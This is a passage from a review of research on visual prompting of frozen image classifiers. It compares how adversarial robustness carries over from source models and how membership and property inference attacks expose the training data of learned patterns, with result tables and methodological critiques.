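| Ordinary | 100.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.4 |
| Adversarially trained | 100.0 | 87.3 | 96.1 | 46.6 | 75.7 |

The adversarially trained network learned to keep its predictions stable under small changes to the training images, but this stability held for only about half of new images. An auditor could attack each image and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly. That guess would be right for 96.1% of training images and 53.4% of other images, or 74.7% overall.

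*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) attributes much of the extra leakage to images that an ordinary network would not have memorised. Images that ordinary training already memorises are hardly more exposed. Leakage can also be reduced with little loss of robustness. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) added a penalty on uneven losses to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The LiRA membership test then identified 12.4% of members, down from 20.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while robust accuracy fell by one point.

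### Four ways to combine source model and pattern training

Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that adversarial training didn't stop a network from being reprogrammed, but they didn't measure whether the reprogrammed network was robust. Zhou and colleagues measured this on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each source network, training the pattern and label mapping on either clean or attacked target images. The attacker could change the target image by up to 4/255 but couldn't change the pattern.

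The table gives their results in percent for XCiT-S12, a vision transformer, with watermarking and a learned linear mapping:

| Source model | Target images in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 93.8 | 12.1 | 77.3 | 0.8 | 88.7 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 74.5 | 44.4 | 52.9 | 24.6 | 87.9 | 42.7 |
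| Adversarially trained | Clean | 92.0 | 38.5 | 74.1 | 22.0 | 80.6 | 20.9 |
| Adversarially trained | Attacked | 89.6 | 57.1 | 72.9 | 38.0 | 79.9 | 50.4 |

The third row is the evidence that robustness is inherited. The pattern and mapping were trained without attacked images, yet robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38.5%, close to the 39.9% that the same network gets on ImageNet. Training on attacked images as well gave the best robust accuracy on all three tasks.

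On these small pictures, training on attacked images helped an ordinary source model more than switching to a robust source model did, though clean accuracy fell sharply on the CIFAR tasks. This didn't hold for larger pictures. On 128 × 128 photographs of pets, training on attacked images raised the ordinary model's robust accuracy only from 0% to 4.0% and cut its clean accuracy from 87.6% to 36.0%. The robust source model reached a robust accuracy of 38.1% with clean training images and 47.1% with attacked ones. One likely reason is that a 128 × 128 picture gives the attacker 16 times as many values to change as a 32 × 32 one.

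The label mapping also matters a great deal here. With a padded pattern and a one-to-one class mapping, the robust source model classified only 40.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 73.0% for the ordinary one. Zhou and colleagues always trained a pattern, so their results don't show how much robustness a linear mapping alone would inherit. Robust accuracy can also be uninformative. In one run on 397 kinds of scene, clean and robust accuracy were both 2.19%, the score a classifier would get by giving every image the same answer.

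Inherited protection is strongest against attacks of the size the source model trained on. For a robust ResNet-18 with clean target training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 35.2% at an attack size of 4/255 to 5.4% at 8/255. Inheritance can also fail altogether, as it did on chest X-rays with watermarking and a linear mapping, where a robust ResNet-18 source scored 9.6% under attack and an ordinary one scored 40.2%. Zhou and colleagues describe the X-ray results as consistent with their main conclusions, but this result contradicts them.

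They present their study as the first on this question, although *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (2023) had already described patterns trained on robust source models. In *Exploring Visual Prompting* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues also found that robustness carries over and clean accuracy falls. Patterns for robust models had recognisable shapes and textures, while those for ordinary models looked like noise. The reported robustness scores are higher than they would be over all images, because Li, Li and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had got right. For flowers with a robust ResNet-50, they report 34.4% under attack, but clean accuracy was 17.7%, so the classifier withstood the attack on about 6% of all images. They also used a one-step attack, which is weaker than PGD.

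### An upper limit that is too high to help

Zhou and colleagues support their findings with a theorem. Write f for the frozen model and g for the classifier that the pattern and mapping make from it. Let f* be the most robust model on the source task among all models of the same family, and g* the classifier that the same pattern and mapping make from f*. Then

R_T(g) ≤ R_S(f) + d(S, T) + R_T(g*) + λ

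The left side is the probability that some allowed change to a target image causes a mistake. The risks on the right are slightly stricter versions of this probability that also count correct answers with a thin margin as partly wrong. On the source task, R_S(f) is the risk of the frozen model and λ is the risk of f*. The term d(S, T) measures the mismatch between the tasks. It is the largest difference, over all models in the family, between how much a model disagrees with f on attacked target images and on attacked source images.

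The theorem applies to a given pattern and mapping, and to whole distributions of images rather than finite training sets, so it doesn't cover overfitting. It also holds for dissimilar tasks, because d(S, T) accounts for any difference between them.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a robust source model lowers R_S(f) and that attacked training images may lower d(S, T). But for an ordinary ImageNet network, R_S(f) alone is about 1, so the theorem's upper limit is uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. For the robust XCiT-S12, R_S(f) is at least 0.60. Unless the same family contains a far more robust model, λ is similar and the limit is again above 1. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

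### Attacks from another network

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested robustness and privacy together in *TARP-VP* (2024). They used a padded pattern with a learned linear mapping on seven source networks, which they describe only as pre-trained on ImageNet. They applied adversarial training to the pattern and mapping and kept the network weights frozen.

Ordinary adversarial training, with PGD attacks on the reprogrammed model itself, failed. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 12% and 41%, and robust accuracy was below 1% for all six networks tested this way. Chen and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between source and target data caused the failure.

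They then made the attacked images on a separate ResNet-18. This is a transfer attack, in which the attacker can't use the gradients of the model under attack and hopes that changes that fool one network will fool another. They trained the pattern and mapping on these images and measured accuracy against the same kind of attack. The membership test asks whether a CIFAR-10 image was in the training data for the pattern and mapping. All figures are percentages:

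| Source network | Clean, ordinary training | Transfer attack, ordinary training | Membership test, ordinary training | Clean, attacked images | Transfer attack, attacked images | Membership test, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 35.6 | 68.9 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 55.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5 | 36.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 64.0 | 62.2 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 86.8 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 62.9 | 50.5 |
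| ViT | 92.7 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 86.6 | 75.3 | 50.5 |
| Swin | 92.7 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 89.7 | 79.1 | 50.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 98.3 | 89.1 | 80.1 | 98.0 | 91.6 | 50.3 |
| EVA | 98.5 | 87.4 | 77.5 | 98.3 | 92.4 | 50.3 |

Training on attacked images raised robustness and lowered privacy exposure for every network, whereas gains in robustness usually come with more exposure. Clean accuracy fell, by up to 16 points on the smaller networks. The changes were in the same direction on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

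A plausible reason is the size of the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images, which lets an attacker infer which images were used in training. Song and colleagues found a gap of almost 50 points, while Chen and colleagues found one of at most about 3 points. A border and a mapping for ten classes have only about 50,000 adjustable values, too few to hold the answer steady around each of 50,000 training images separately.

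However, the test covers only robustness to transferred attacks, which is much weaker than robustness to direct ones. After ordinary training, ConvNeXt scored 89.1% against the transfer attack but at best 43.2% against a direct one. Chen and colleagues don't report direct attacks on the models they trained with transferred images. They also used the same ResNet-18 to generate the training and test attacks, so attacks from a different model might be more effective.

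The high membership scores in the fourth column are also odd. The ConvNeXt classifier got 99.3% of its training images and 98.3% of the test images right, yet the membership test identified members 80.1% of the time. I doubt that so few adjustable values memorised that much. If the researchers processed training and test images differently, part of the drop to 50.3% might not come from memorisation.

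### What the pattern gives away

The pattern can leak information even if no one queries a classifier. Wu and colleagues consider a provider that trains patterns on private images and gives them to customers. A customer who knows which frozen model a pattern was trained for then tries to infer properties of the training set as a whole.

The customer trains 2,000 shadow patterns on similar data with known make-up and treats each one as a picture. An image classifier then learns to predict the make-up from the picture. Wu and colleagues tested it on 400 other patterns, each a 30-pixel frame, and asked whether 30% or 70% of the people in the training photographs were men, or were young. Guessing would be right half the time, and the attack accuracies in percent were:

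| Dataset and question | ResNet-18 | Big Transfer | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, share of men | 99.75 | 99.25 | 93.00 |
| CelebA, share of young people | 93.00 | 90.75 | 81.00 |
| UTKFace, share of men | 80.50 | 80.50 | 82.00 |
| UTKFace, share of young people | 81.75 | 87.50 | 84.00 |
| AFAD, share of men | 80.75 | 78.00 | 72.25 |

The attack also distinguished patterns trained on 500 images from those trained on 2,000 every time. When it had to choose among five possible shares of men in the training data, from 10% to 90%, it was right 90.25% of the time. About 400 shadow patterns gave nearly the same accuracy, but the customer needed similar data and the same frozen model.

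The 93% accuracy that Wu and colleagues reached with membership tests came from badly overfitted patterns. They trained each pattern on only 2,000 images for 1,000 passes. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, guessing that an image was in the training set whenever the classifier labeled it correctly was right 76.0% of the time, which implies a gap of 52 points between training and test accuracy. With 5,000 training images, the accuracy of the best membership test on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 64.0%.

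Wu and colleagues then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the finished pattern. At σ = 0.6, all the membership tests performed close to chance, even when the attacker trained on equally noisy shadow patterns. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.4% at that noise level and fell to 29.7% at σ = 0.8.

Adding noise to the patterns didn't hide facts about the whole training set. An attacker who ignored the noise could only guess on CelebA and UTKFace once σ reached 2, but by then the patterns were much less useful. An attacker who trained on noisy patterns did almost as well at σ = 1 as without noise, and could still infer the size of the training set at σ = 5. This makes sense if information about such a fact is spread over many of the frame's 69,840 values, because the attacker's classifier can then average out noise that differs from value to value.

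### Where the results can't be compared

Across the studies, an ordinary source model usually gives little protection against a direct attack. Training on attacked images fixed this for Zhou and colleagues but not for Chen and colleagues. Attack size probably explains much of the difference, since Zhou and colleagues used 4/255 in their main experiments and Chen and colleagues used 8/255. When Zhou and colleagues used 8/255 with a padded pattern on an ordinary ResNet-18, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 20.5% and robust accuracy was 15.9%.

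The privacy results differ even more. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the membership test was right 86.6% of the time for Wu and colleagues and 51.7% for Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trained for 20 passes instead of 1,000, had 50,000 images available instead of 2,000, and learned the label mapping instead of fixing it. Fewer passes and more images should reduce overfitting, so the two results are compatible.

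Both teams tested equal numbers of members and non-members, and Chen and colleagues also chose the threshold that worked best on the model under test. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) gives both choices as reasons published attacks look stronger than they are. When members make up less than half of the examples, a larger share of the examples the attack labels as members are non-members.

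The measurements also concern different training sets. Song and colleagues measured how much an adversarially trained network reveals about its own training images, while Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measured leaks about the target images. Anyone who has the frozen weights can still test whether an image was in the source training set, just as they could before reprogramming. The test is harder for someone who sees only the reprogrammed outputs, but none of these studies measured how much harder. Nor did any of them run a membership test on a pattern learned for an adversarially trained source model, where the reprogrammed classifier could inherit both the robustness and the privacy leak.
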